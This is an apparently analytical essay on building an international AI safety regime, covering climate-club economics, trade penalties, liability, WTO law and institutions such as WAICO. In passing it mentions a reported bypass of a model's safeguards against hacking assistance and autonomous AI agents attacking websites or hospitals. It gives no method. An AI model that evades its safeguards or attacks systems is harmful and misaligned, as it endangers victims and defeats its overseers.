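Without the tariff, joining costs the United States $11.9 billion a year in emission cuts and saves it $10.7 billion in climate damage. If it stays out, it spends $0.3 billion and still avoids $7.3 billion in damage, mostly because other countries cut their emissions. With the 4 per cent tariff, staying out also costs it $15.6 billion in trade, while joining earns it $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on the remaining non-members.

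A higher carbon price makes joining more expensive but doesn't change what the tariff costs outsiders. At medium tariffs, so few regions joined under the $100 target that the average carbon price was lower than under the $50 target. For AI, this favours starting with moderate standards, such as tests before release and better security for model files. A club that required a long pause in development would need far larger penalties.

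### Where the model fits AI badly

Nordhaus's tariffs benefit the countries that impose them, as the American figures show. A ban on AI imports would instead deprive members of products they want, and a ban on chip exports would reduce their companies' sales. Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and he would amend trade law to prohibit retaliation. The United States or China could respond to such bans by restricting goods that members need.

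Nordhaus's tariff applies to everything an outsider sells. He rejected the more common proposal to tax imports according to their carbon content, because it would do little to make countries join. For example, the United States burns a lot of coal to generate electricity but exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity. The IAIO's import ban looks more like the proposal he rejected, since it applies only to products with AI in their supply chain. The ban will become stronger as companies use AI to make more things, but for now a state that uses its most powerful models mainly at home has less to fear. A tariff on all goods from uncertified states would hurt more, but Nordhaus warns about the danger to the trading system, and such a tariff would also raise the legal problems that the next section covers.

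The model also assumes that states carry out what they agree to. Officials can look up a carbon tax, but they may not know what a developer is training. In the model, climate damage rises steadily with emissions, with no catastrophic threshold. One country's extra emissions do limited harm, whereas a single dangerous AI model might do a great deal. Planners therefore cannot use the 2 per cent tariff to decide how large an AI penalty should be. The finding that applies best to AI is that voluntary rules will attract few states if outsiders get the same safety without following them.

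### What members could gain

Benefits count in the compliance condition only if a state can lose them. A member might get cheap access to frontier models over the internet, or computing time for its researchers, and the provider could end either as soon as the state lost its certificate. But if the state received a copy of the model or a shipment of chips, it would keep them after leaving the regime.

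In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies that would develop leading models or distribute access to them. They compare it to organisations such as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, and tentatively suggest that shared access could encourage states to join a regime. They also warn that many societies lack the internet service, computing power and training to make good use of the models. Free access may be worth very little to a country without these unless members also pay for some of them.

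Joint research could be another benefit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals for an international laboratory that would pool money and talent. A state that broke the rules could lose its scientists' places there. But neither a laboratory nor shared models would offer much to the United States or China, which have plenty of their own. They have more to gain from foreign customers and from confidence that the other is following the rules.

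The compliance condition assumes that a state can choose to comply, but a government without enough skilled staff may break the rules by accident. Leading regulators could help such a government build its own regulator by lending it experts and sharing testing methods, and the IAIO could monitor its firms on request. In aviation, for example, after ICAO audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. The country resolved the serious safety concern that had prompted the help. Other members cannot take such training back, so it gives a state little reason to stay, but it is still worth providing because a better regulator also finds more violations.

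Members can easily suspend a state's say in the rules. That say is worth more when states disagree more, and they may disagree a lot. In one version of Nordhaus's model, the carbon price that best served China was $14, while the best price was $28 for the United States and $38 for the European Union. Yet every region preferred a weak agreement to none. States will probably disagree similarly about how many tests a developer must run, so a say in the rules could be worth having even for a state that expects to lose some arguments.

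Dividing the benefits could create new disputes. Nordhaus imagines three regions that share a gain of 300 equally but can change the split by majority vote. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave 80 for the third, which can then win over one of the two with a better offer. His model avoids this by allowing no payments between members. An AI regime that wants poorer countries to join can't do the same, but its founders could fix a formula for sharing computing time and require a large majority to change it.

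### Does sharing spread the danger?

Shared access could spread the capabilities the regime is meant to contain. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues acknowledge that dual use may limit how widely a Collaborative could distribute its models. In the nuclear case, Trager and colleagues write that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to discover technological secrets, and they cite Matthew Fuhrmann's *Atomic Assistance* (2012), which argues that "Atoms for Peace" programmes cause nuclear insecurity.

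This is a very good reason not to hand out the weights of frontier models. It is a weaker objection to access over the internet, where the provider keeps the model, checks who is using it and can refuse dangerous requests. Distillation is still a risk, but hosting a model no more capable than the best open-weight ones would add little to that risk.

The shared service could leave out the newest hacking and biology functions or limit them to approved users. That would make membership somewhat less valuable, but the trade-off seems reasonable. Members could likewise offer computing time in a monitored data centre instead of shipping chips abroad.

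### Liability alongside licensing

Trade penalties fall on a whole country, including developers that followed the rules, while legal liability falls on the company that caused the harm. Because the amount the company owes depends on how much harm it did, liability accounts for the harm to other people that the state's compliance condition leaves out.

Trager and colleagues want states to coordinate their liability laws as well as their licences. They point out that American law has significant gaps. For many potential harms, victims may struggle even to establish a right to sue, and consumer protection depends mainly on action by the Federal Trade Commission. They recommend new penalties for companies that violate standards for responsible development and release.

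A licence lets a regulator check a developer before it trains or releases a model, but the regulator can only require precautions it has thought of. Liability, which applies after harm occurs, gives the developer a reason to look for others. A company that passed every required test but ignored a warning from its own staff might still have to pay damages.

However, a company cannot pay more than it has. If a developer worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, its victims will recover at most 5 per cent of their losses, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to avoid a $1 trillion disaster than a $50 billion one. Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized losses, but few insurers could cover a catastrophe. Liability can therefore support licensing but cannot replace it for the most dangerous models.

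Foreign victims would also need a court that could hear their claims. The IAIO could require every certified state to let foreigners sue its developers on the same terms as its own citizens. Courts could treat a breach of the developer's licence as evidence of fault, so that a Kenyan hospital suing a Californian developer would not have to reconstruct what went wrong inside the developer's laboratory.

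If developers had to pay for harm they cause abroad, they would have less reason to lobby their government for weak tests. A government could still protect a favoured company by blocking lawsuits against it, but the IAIO would then have grounds to withdraw the state's certificate.

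## Whether trade-linked enforcement works and is lawful

Losing a certificate would worry a government only if the trade restrictions that followed were costly and other members could lawfully impose them. Trager and colleagues are optimistic that both conditions would hold. Their evidence that trade penalties work is weaker than it looks, and part of their legal argument depends on that evidence.

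### Treaties about trade and treaties enforced by trade

The paper's main statistical support is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), a review that found 224 studies measuring treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security mostly did not.

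Trager and colleagues cite this as evidence that treaties do better when they have "a trade component", or when trade and finance laws help to enforce them. But the finding concerns treaties about trade or finance, such as an agreement to lower tariffs. A safety treaty that members enforce with import bans would be in another category. Mathieu Poirier, who worked on the review, says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade and finance treaties succeeded with or without an enforcement mechanism, so their success is poor evidence for trade penalties.

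Another of the review's results supports the IAIO plan more. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that in the other five fields, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design choice associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This is a good reason to attach some penalty to AI safety rules and not to rely only on published audits.

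However, the result doesn't isolate the effect of trade bans, because enforcement is a broad category. The review's protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, gives legal penalties, fines and "naming and shaming" as examples. Governments may also accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, which would make the sanctions look more effective than they are.

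### What FATF's grey list does to capital flows

FATF's lists provide better measurements of what happens to a state when an international body finds its rules inadequate. A grey-listed country has agreed to fix its weaknesses while FATF monitors it. The listing doesn't formally limit transactions, but foreign banks may reduce their business there to avoid the extra risk and paperwork.

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. They used machine learning to choose which of many other influences on capital flows to control for. Grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

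A newer estimate is much smaller. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) used data on 86 countries, 45 of which FATF had grey-listed, and found that inflows of foreign money fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. Comparing flows just before and just after FATF published its decisions gave a similar drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

The two papers use different data and methods, and Lagarda and Verastegui deliberately measure only the effect of the formal listing. Their estimate leaves out banks that had already pulled back during the evaluation, so the total cost may be higher. Several older studies found little or no effect, but one that used records of bank payments found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad. A moderate cost seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

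Lagarda and Verastegui acknowledge that these figures don't show that grey-listing reduces money laundering. Some of the missing money may move to informal transfer services or cryptocurrencies. The effect was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and in those more open to trade, so it is very weak evidence of how the United States or China would respond to losing an AI certificate.

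After FATF removed them from the list, countries regained only 40 to 70 per cent of the inflows they had lost, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. A penalty that continues after a state has complied gives it less reason to comply. An AI regime should therefore restore market access automatically when it restores a certificate, though it couldn't force companies to return to suppliers they had replaced.

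FATF's experience also suggests that private companies can do much of the enforcing. Banks avoid listed countries partly because regulators may punish them for handling criminal money. Companies that buy AI currently face no comparable risk. If members made buyers liable for harm from uncertified models, many buyers would probably stop using those models without waiting for an inspection.

### Planes, ships and refrigerators

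The US Federal Aviation Administration puts foreign regulators into one of two categories. If a country falls into Category 2, its airlines can't add new services to the United States, and American airlines can't sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own codes. Mexico fell into Category 2 in May 2021 and returned to Category 1 in September 2023, after changing its aviation law and receiving technical help from the agency.

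Mexican airlines depend heavily on the American market, so the downgrade gave their government a strong reason to act. But one recovery isn't enough to show how much of the improvement came from the penalty and how much from the help. The rating also measures how well a regulator meets ICAO standards, not how many accidents its airlines have.

Port inspections put direct pressure on shipowners because a detained ship earns nothing. According to Trager and colleagues, ships from states that follow IMO rules may also face inspections and delays if they visit the ports of states that don't. This gives owners a reason to avoid those ports, which adds to the pressure on the governments of the states that break the rules.

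The results are hard to judge from detention figures, because if a port detains fewer ships each year, the fleet may have become safer or the worst ships may be sailing to ports with weaker inspections. Hoffman and colleagues' result for maritime treaties is discouraging, but it is an average across treaties and does not test detention.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most encouraging example. It barred members from trading ozone-destroying chemicals with non-members and from importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Every UN member state had joined by 2009. But a fund also paid many of the poorer countries' costs, and industry found substitutes for the chemicals. The trade limits probably helped, since a country outside the treaty would have lost suppliers and customers, but nobody can say how many countries would have joined without them.

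The treaty also required its members to consider banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with an ozone-destroying solvent. In 1993 the members decided such a ban was not feasible. The IAIO plan's rule on products designed with AI would be similar.

### Two success figures

Trager and colleagues give two figures as evidence that regimes like theirs succeed. The first is that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, the year of ICAO's founding treaty, to 23 in 2019, although airlines carried vastly more passengers. Flying clearly became much safer, but the world was at war in 1944, and over the next 75 years aircraft makers introduced jet engines, better navigation and more reliable parts. ICAO didn't begin its safety audits until 1999, and the American ratings date from 1992, so most of the period came before the two features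 of aviation that the IAIO would copy.

A better test would compare countries that lost their top American rating with similar countries that kept it, counting serious accidents per million flights before and after the downgrade. Even this would need many years of data, because fatal accidents are now rare.

The second figure, already mentioned, is the share of countries with satisfactory laws against money laundering, which rose from 36 to 76 per cent in ten years. This is better evidence that international evaluation can change what governments do, because the laws are FATF's direct target. Many countries passed them while FATF was evaluating and listing states, and the pressure very likely had some effect. But nearly every country was under the same pressure, so there is no comparison group.

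The figure also does not show whether the laws reduced crime, and Trager and colleagues note that trends in money laundering are inherently hard to assess. Similarly, a rise in the number of countries that require AI models to be tested before release would not prove that the tests had made models safer.

### Finding the model inside a product

Border officials can inspect an imported plane or ship, but with imported software they may have nothing to inspect. A translation program, for example, may send each sentence to a server abroad, where the supplier can replace the model without changing anything on the customer's computer. Trager and colleagues expect export control systems will have to develop to deal with this.

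It is therefore most practical to enforce the rule through the company that buys or sells the software. An importer's contracts could require the tracing records described earlier and notice of any change of model. The importer could check its bills and network records to see which AI services its systems contact. If the supplier runs the model on its servers, the importer would need the right to send an auditor.

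Companies had to do some of this work in June 2026, when the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggested that businesses check model names and aliases, the rules that send requests to different models, and suppliers' documents. A program might use a restricted model only as a backup when its usual one fails, so checking only the main settings could miss it. These companies had honest suppliers, but a supplier trying to hide an uncertified model would give it another name.

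Products designed with AI are much harder to restrict, because a set of car brakes does not show which model an engineer used to design it, and the engineer may have used several. Members of the Montreal Protocol gave up on a similar rule for products made with, but not containing, controlled chemicals, so AI regulators should probably not start with one. They could instead restrict only products that contain a model or call on one while running. This would put less pressure on states whose companies use AI mainly in design and manufacturing, but importers might be able to comply.

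Open-weight models create a different difficulty because domestic companies can build products from them. Suppose a developer in an uncertified state publishes a model, and a company in Berlin downloads it, trains it further and sells the result to German hospitals. The hospitals aren't importing anything, so Germany would need a rule on domestic sales as well as imports, and would have to enforce it against its own companies.

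The rule would also have to count the original training. Otherwise, a company could take an uncertified model, train it a little more in Germany and call it German. If the developer's state lost its certificate in March, regulators would have to decide what happens to copies that hospitals installed in January. An immediate ban could disrupt the hospitals' work, while an exemption for old copies would let companies stock up whenever a state seemed likely to fail its audit. A fixed period for replacing the model seems fairest.

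These measures would not stop criminals from downloading the model, but they could reduce what the developer earns from running it for paying customers or supporting companies that use it. Export restrictions would probably be a more effective penalty for open-weight developers that depend on imported chips.

### The case under trade law

An import ban on AI from uncertified states would normally break two basic rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty on trade in goods. WTO members generally may not ban one another's products, and they must treat similar products from different members alike. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) would matter for models that customers use over the internet, though its rules on market access bind a country only in the sectors it has agreed to open. Trager and colleagues call it debatable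 whether trade law applies to AI at all, but assume that it does.

Both treaties let a state restrict trade to protect life or health. The restriction must be necessary, and the state may not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as cover for protecting its own industry. To decide whether a restriction is necessary, WTO judges weigh the importance of the goal, how much the restriction contributes to it and how much it limits trade. They then ask whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

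Trager and colleagues think their controls would probably pass this test if they are effective at reducing the risks from AI. That condition is hard to meet, because other regimes offer only indirect evidence that such controls would work. Members would also have to apply the rules at home. In 2005, for example, the United States lost part of a case about its restrictions on online gambling because one of its laws appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races.

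The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers goods, encourages governments to base their product rules on international standards. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could supply those standards. But its standards might not qualify as international if the IAIO chose its own members. In a 2012 dispute over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, the WTO's Appellate Body refused to treat a regional agreement's standard as international, because countries could join the agreement only by invitation. The IAIO could avoid this problem by letting any WTO member join on the same terms.

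### How far the security exception goes

GATT, GATS and the WTO's treaty on intellectual property also have a security exception. Trager and colleagues quote the part that lets a state take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The rest of the sentence limits this to actions that concern nuclear material or military supplies, or that are taken in time of war or "other emergency in international relations".

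Some governments, including the United States, argued that each state could decide for itself whether the exception applied. WTO panels have rejected that view since 2019.

| Dispute | Panel report | Did the exception apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine against Russia, over limits on goods crossing Russia | 2019 | Yes |
| Qatar against Saudi Arabia, over the protection of broadcasting rights | 2020 | For some measures but not others |
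| China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey against the United States, over steel and aluminium tariffs | 2022 | No |
| Hong Kong against the United States, over "Made in China" labels | 2022 | No |

In the Russian case, the panel decided for itself that the conflict with Ukraine was an emergency, then gave Russia considerable freedom in how to respond. The steel panels said that an emergency had to be comparable to war in its impact on international relations. A permanent ban on insufficiently tested AI would probably not meet that standard in peacetime, though a temporary ban might if a hostile state's AI had just shut down another country's hospitals. The IAIO's ordinary trade rules should therefore rely on the exception for life and health.

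A government that loses such a case may not have to change anything. The Appellate Body stopped working in December 2019 because it had too few members, so the United States kept the steel and labelling rulings from taking effect by appealing them. Legality still matters, because smaller countries may hesitate to join a regime that exposes them to lawful retaliation by a major trading partner.

### Punishing a company for its government's failings

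The most serious legal objection is that jurisdictional certification judges a product by the country it comes from. Members would exclude a model because its developer's government had failed an audit, even if the model passed every safety test that models from certified states pass.

The United States lost a similar case in 1998. It had banned shrimp from countries it did not certify as protecting sea turtles, even when the shrimp were caught by boats using the same turtle-saving equipment as American ones. The Appellate Body accepted the goal of protecting turtles but found the discrimination unjustifiable. It objected that the United States expected other governments to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, and had negotiated seriously with some countries but not others. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld a revised version of the ban, which accepted comparably effective foreign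 programmes.

The IAIO would be in a better position than the United States was in 1998, because many countries would agree on the standards and each could write its own law to meet them. But it would still have to explain why it excludes the careful developer. It could argue that one good set of test results doesn't replace continuous supervision by a regulator. That argument is reasonable for a developer that keeps training new models, but less convincing for a single model that independent evaluators have examined thoroughly.

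The regime could let a developer in an uncertified state apply for direct inspection by the IAIO and sell its model in member countries if it passes. The Montreal Protocol has a comparable exemption for non-member states, which can trade like members if a meeting of the parties finds that they comply with the rules. Exempting developers would weaken the penalty, because a government could refuse certification while its best companies continued to sell abroad. That is probably acceptable in exchange for a rule that can survive a legal challenge. If the home state refused to let the inspectors in, members would have a much better reason to exclude the model.

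The same objection is another reason to leave out products that AI merely helped to design. An importing country can test a set of brakes directly, which would restrict trade much less than banning them.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

A US export control directive in June 2026 shows how quickly a home state can cut off a model. According to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*, Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It ordered the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company switched off both models for all customers. The National Law Review calls the directive the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

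The government seems to have been concerned about a way to bypass the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with certain hacking tasks. *US Govt Orders Anthropic To Suspend Foreign Access To Fable 5* reports that Anthropic disputed how serious this was, saying that the demonstration had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the models were offline for 18 days before the Commerce Department lifted the controls, and that access began to return on 1 July.

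One order to one company removed the models from customers everywhere, a scale on which no port or airport authority could act. This is good evidence that export controls can work on a model that customers reach only through its developer. It does not provide evidence that an import ban would work, because the importing countries took no part. The government also could not have recalled an open-weight model this way.

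The order also led to American customers losing access along with everyone else, because Anthropic did not try to separate its users by nationality. A restriction on customers in uncertified states would be easier to apply, since a provider could start with billing addresses and network locations. Some customers would still evade it by using a reseller or disguising their location.

A more important difference is that conditional market access gives a foreign government a way to regain the trade. In June, customers in Germany and Japan lost the models because of a suspected flaw in an American product. Their governments had broken no rule and could do nothing to restore access. Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, and no outside body could judge who was right. An IAIO could at least publish a standard for such a flaw and have evaluators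 from several countries examine the evidence.

If such cut-offs happen again, foreign companies will have more reason to use open-weight models that no government can switch off. Losing access to American models would then hurt them less, so the threat of a cut-off would be a weaker incentive to follow safety rules.

### Chip exports to China

American policy on chip exports has changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government began to require a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier limits, and sales stopped. By August the government had agreed to allow sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications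 for such chips case by case.

None of these decisions depended on whether China tested its developers' models for safety, so improving its regulator would not have gained it the H200 or kept it the H20. The controls may have slowed Chinese developers by limiting their computing power, though nobody can observe how they would have done with unlimited chips. In 2026 their best open-weight models were still only months behind the closed frontier. The policy therefore tests whether one country can hold back another's technology, not whether the offer of chips can persuade a government to adopt safety rules.

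The offer may also be less attractive than American officials assume. Chinese authorities have discouraged companies from buying some of Nvidia's chips, partly to support domestic manufacturers. As those manufacturers improve, foreign chips will become less valuable to China, so the offer would be more effective if made soon.

Any promise to supply chips to certified states would also have to hold when American policy changes. An agreement could bar suppliers from stopping deliveries to a certified state unless the IAIO had withdrawn its certificate. This would require the United States to give up some of its freedom to change export policy at short notice, and its conduct towards both Nvidia and Anthropic suggests that it values that freedom highly.

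## Who founds the institution and who may join

A government will want to know who wrote the agreement and who else has joined before it gives up some control over its chip exports. Both depend partly on the institution's legal form. The founders could choose a UN body, a separate organisation with its own treaty, an informal club of states, a private non-profit body or a partnership between governments and companies.

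### Five legal forms

The UN General Assembly can create a body by a vote, with no treaty for parliaments to ratify, as it did with the UN Environment Programme in 1972. Such a body can start quickly and every member country has a say in it, but it can't oblige governments to do anything. UN agencies with stronger powers have their own treaties, which can take a long time to enter into force. The treaty that created the International Maritime Organization was adopted in 1948 and entered into force in 1958.

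A separate treaty organisation also has to wait for ratification, but its founders can choose its members and powers. The IAEA reports to the UN but is formally independent, and its statute took effect about nine months after states approved it in 1956. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights has moved much more slowly. It took about two years to negotiate and opened for signature in September 2024, according to GPPi's *global ai regulation at a time of transformation* (2026). Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, wrote in August 2026 that nobody had ratified it.

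Clubs can be much faster. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at a summit in 1989 without a treaty, and FATF published its first 40 recommendations the following April. Its power comes mainly from the pressure its members can put on outsiders. In June 2000 it named 15 non-member countries and territories as uncooperative. Russia was one of them, and by 2003 it had changed its laws and joined. The listing apparently worked, but the countries on it had no part in writing the rules FATF judged them by.

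The best-known private body of this kind is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit company that has coordinated the internet's domain names since 1998. Companies, engineers and user groups develop its policies, while governments give advice that its board can reject. ICANN has power because nearly every computer relies on the same master list of top-level domains, such as .org. A company in any country generally has to sign a contract with ICANN to run a new top-level domain.

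Other governments complained for years about the contract through which the United States supervised ICANN until 2016. Critics also say that ICANN is too close to the industry whose fees fund it. In 2019 a private equity firm advised by a former ICANN chief executive agreed to pay $1.135 billion for the organisation that runs .org. ICANN blocked the sale in April 2020 after California's attorney general objected. The attorney general answers only to Californian voters, although charities all over the world use .org addresses.

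Like ICANN, a private AI body could hire engineers at industry salaries and change its rules without waiting for parliaments. But AI has no equivalent of ICANN's master list, because a model works whether or not anyone has registered it. The closest equivalent is access to advanced chips, which governments control, so a private body would need their help to bind a developer that did not want to join.

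Gavi, the vaccine alliance, is a public-private partnership that pools money from governments and private donors to buy vaccines for poorer countries. It began in 2000 with $750 million from the Gates Foundation. Vaccine makers sit on its board, which gives it direct access to people who know how to produce vaccines. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, has complained that Gavi pays these companies too much. Most of the money from a $1.5 billion scheme for pneumococcal vaccines went to Pfizer and GSK.

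Gavi also has little influence over rich countries. COVAX, the Covid-19 vaccine-sharing programme that Gavi helped to lead, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach one billion until January 2022, partly because rich countries had bought much of the early supply directly from manufacturers. In 2025 the United States said it would stop funding Gavi. A similar partnership could be a good way to give poorer countries access to AI models, but it would be poorly suited to deciding whether the United States had broken safety rules, especially with developers on its board.

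| Form | Speed | Legitimacy | Access to expertise | Power over states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN body | Fast by Assembly vote, slow by treaty | High; every member can take part | Moderate | Weak, unless a treaty adds to it |
| Separate treaty organisation | Usually slow | Good among members | Moderate | Potentially strong over members |
| Club | Fast | Poor among outsiders | Good if leading AI states belong | Strong over states that need members' markets |
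| Private non-profit (ICANN) | Fast | Disputed | Very good | Weak, unless it controls something states need |
| Public-private partnership (Gavi) | Fairly fast | Mixed; donors have a lot of influence | Very good | Some over recipients, little over rich states |

A club seems the best way to begin the IAIO. Its members could start applying common standards without first ratifying a treaty. They would probably want a treaty later, because a government can leave an informal club overnight.

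### One central body or several

The founders also have to decide how much work to give one institution. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked for lessons in the history of trade, environmental and other agreements. Their best argument for a central body is that it can settle conflicts between rules. The Montreal Protocol, for example, encouraged companies to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. No environmental body had authority over both ozone depletion and climate change, and almost thirty years passed before the treaty's members agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons.

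AI rules could conflict in a similar way. One body might tell developers to publish their models so that poorer countries can use them, while another tells developers to keep model files secure. A central body would also be cheaper for small countries, which can't afford to send experts to a dozen organisations.

Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expect several overlapping institutions, which political scientists call a regime complex. They argue that different tasks need different members. Every country should probably have access to a scientific assessment of AI, but talks about a dangerous capability may succeed only among the few states that have it. Some tasks can start with a declaration or a shared norm while a treaty is years away. Klein and Patrick accept that this arrangement can leave gaps, duplicate work and let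 governments choose whichever body suits them best.

Cihon and colleagues add that a central body may be slow and brittle. If it fails publicly, governments may lose confidence in any later attempt. If it survives but achieves little, it can hinder better alternatives. They are less sure whether companies would find it easier to influence one central body or several separate ones. Lobbyists can concentrate their efforts on a central body, but powerful companies can also afford to send people to every meeting of several bodies, while their critics can't.

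For AI as a whole, the case for several bodies is stronger, because governments disagree about too much to put everything in one negotiation. Certification is an exception, because conditional market access depends on a single answer to whether a state is certified. If one organisation approved a state and another rejected it, an importer would not know whether its software was legal, and every government would apply to the more lenient organisation. States could therefore keep certification in one body and leave science, incident reports and shared access to separate bodies. This fits the view of Cihon and colleagues that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial.

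### What the UN has set up

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a single resolution creating two bodies that deal only with non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits without telling governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting, first held in July 2026, where governments and others can discuss that evidence.

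Magliveras criticizes these efforts harshly, writing that they can't produce binding rules and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. He is right about their powers, but a regime also needs agreed facts. If the panel could say with some authority which hacking skills make a model dangerous, a certifying body could use that finding in a standard. Governments would also find it harder to dismiss a threshold based on the finding as a trick by a rival country's companies.

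A larger worry is the panel's standing with the United States, the leading AI state, which voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. Universal membership gives a UN body legitimacy among most countries, but it does not oblige the United States to heed it.

### The organisation in Shanghai

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the first treaty organisation created specifically for AI. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but no G7 or EU country (The Business Times, *Waico*). Eight more countries joined afterwards, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. By November the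 total was 38.

Like the IAIO plan, the agreement covers only civilian AI, but the two otherwise have little in common. According to Magliveras, who goes through the text article by article, WAICO is to match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, help members build their own capacity, encourage open-source AI, and align members' strategies, governance rules and technical standards. None of these functions would let it audit a regulator, inspect a developer or penalise a member. WAICO's Council can accept money from companies and individuals as well as governments, provided the money doesn't distort the organisation's aims.

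Any state may apply, and the agreement sets no conditions for entry. This appeals to countries that want technology and have no frontier developers to regulate, but it also means that membership is not evidence that a country's AI is safe. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities, and asks whether they will shape the standards or just adopt Chinese ones. Because China has the only leading AI industry among them, the other members seem more likely to adopt Chinese standards at first.

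It is unclear whether the agreement, which needs only three ratifications, is in force. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, according to the text of its decision. Russia's government followed on 18 November and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China, Vesti.ru reported. A third country may have approved it, but this has not been widely reported. The Russian business site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the agreement's entry into force, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's decree and may have confused the two. The members nevertheless held a first summit in Beijing in November, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

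WAICO needs only three ratifications to begin, and Magliveras warns that it could start as little more than an arrangement between two or three governments. The low threshold also prevents a few slow parliaments from holding up everyone else.

Western governments would be wrong to dismiss the whole project, partly because some countries are interested in both camps: Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan belong to WAICO and also signed the September Call for Control. They evidently don't think they have to choose between Chinese technology and international safety rules, and they could carry a testing standard from one group to the other. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and said at the conference the next day that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*).

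Shortly before a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen in November, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called on the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The same report says observers see WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for AI and chips against China. An AI safety club would badly need the governments in Pax Silica because they have a say over the chip supply. But a group that exists to reduce its members' dependence on China would find it hard to offer China certification on fair terms.

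### The US–China dialogue

The two governments are preparing a direct channel. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in late September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, and a separate line of communication for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was due to meet by November. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, the announcement gave no starting date for the incident channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose.

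It is uncertain whether the promised exchange took place. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state agency Sputnik, quoted Scott Bessent on 11 November as saying that the United States had established the dialogue. But he said the two countries were still setting up the incident channel, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Neither government appears to have published an account of a meeting by early December. They may have met privately, so the lack of an account is only weak evidence that the talks had stalled.

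The channel will also depend on what each government knows about its own companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to make their major AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. He suggested an autonomous agent breaking into websites in either country as one possible trigger. Even with those rules, a hotline between governments might have gone unused during the July attack, because OpenAI noticed the attack only after it was over.

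Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries can support. If he is right, the dialogue won't produce common standards soon. It could still make them easier to negotiate later, because officials who regularly discuss incidents will learn what the other side means by words like "serious". No other country takes part, though, so if an American AI agent attacked a hospital in a third country, that country would not necessarily hear about it through the dialogue.

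### What the laboratory leaders propose

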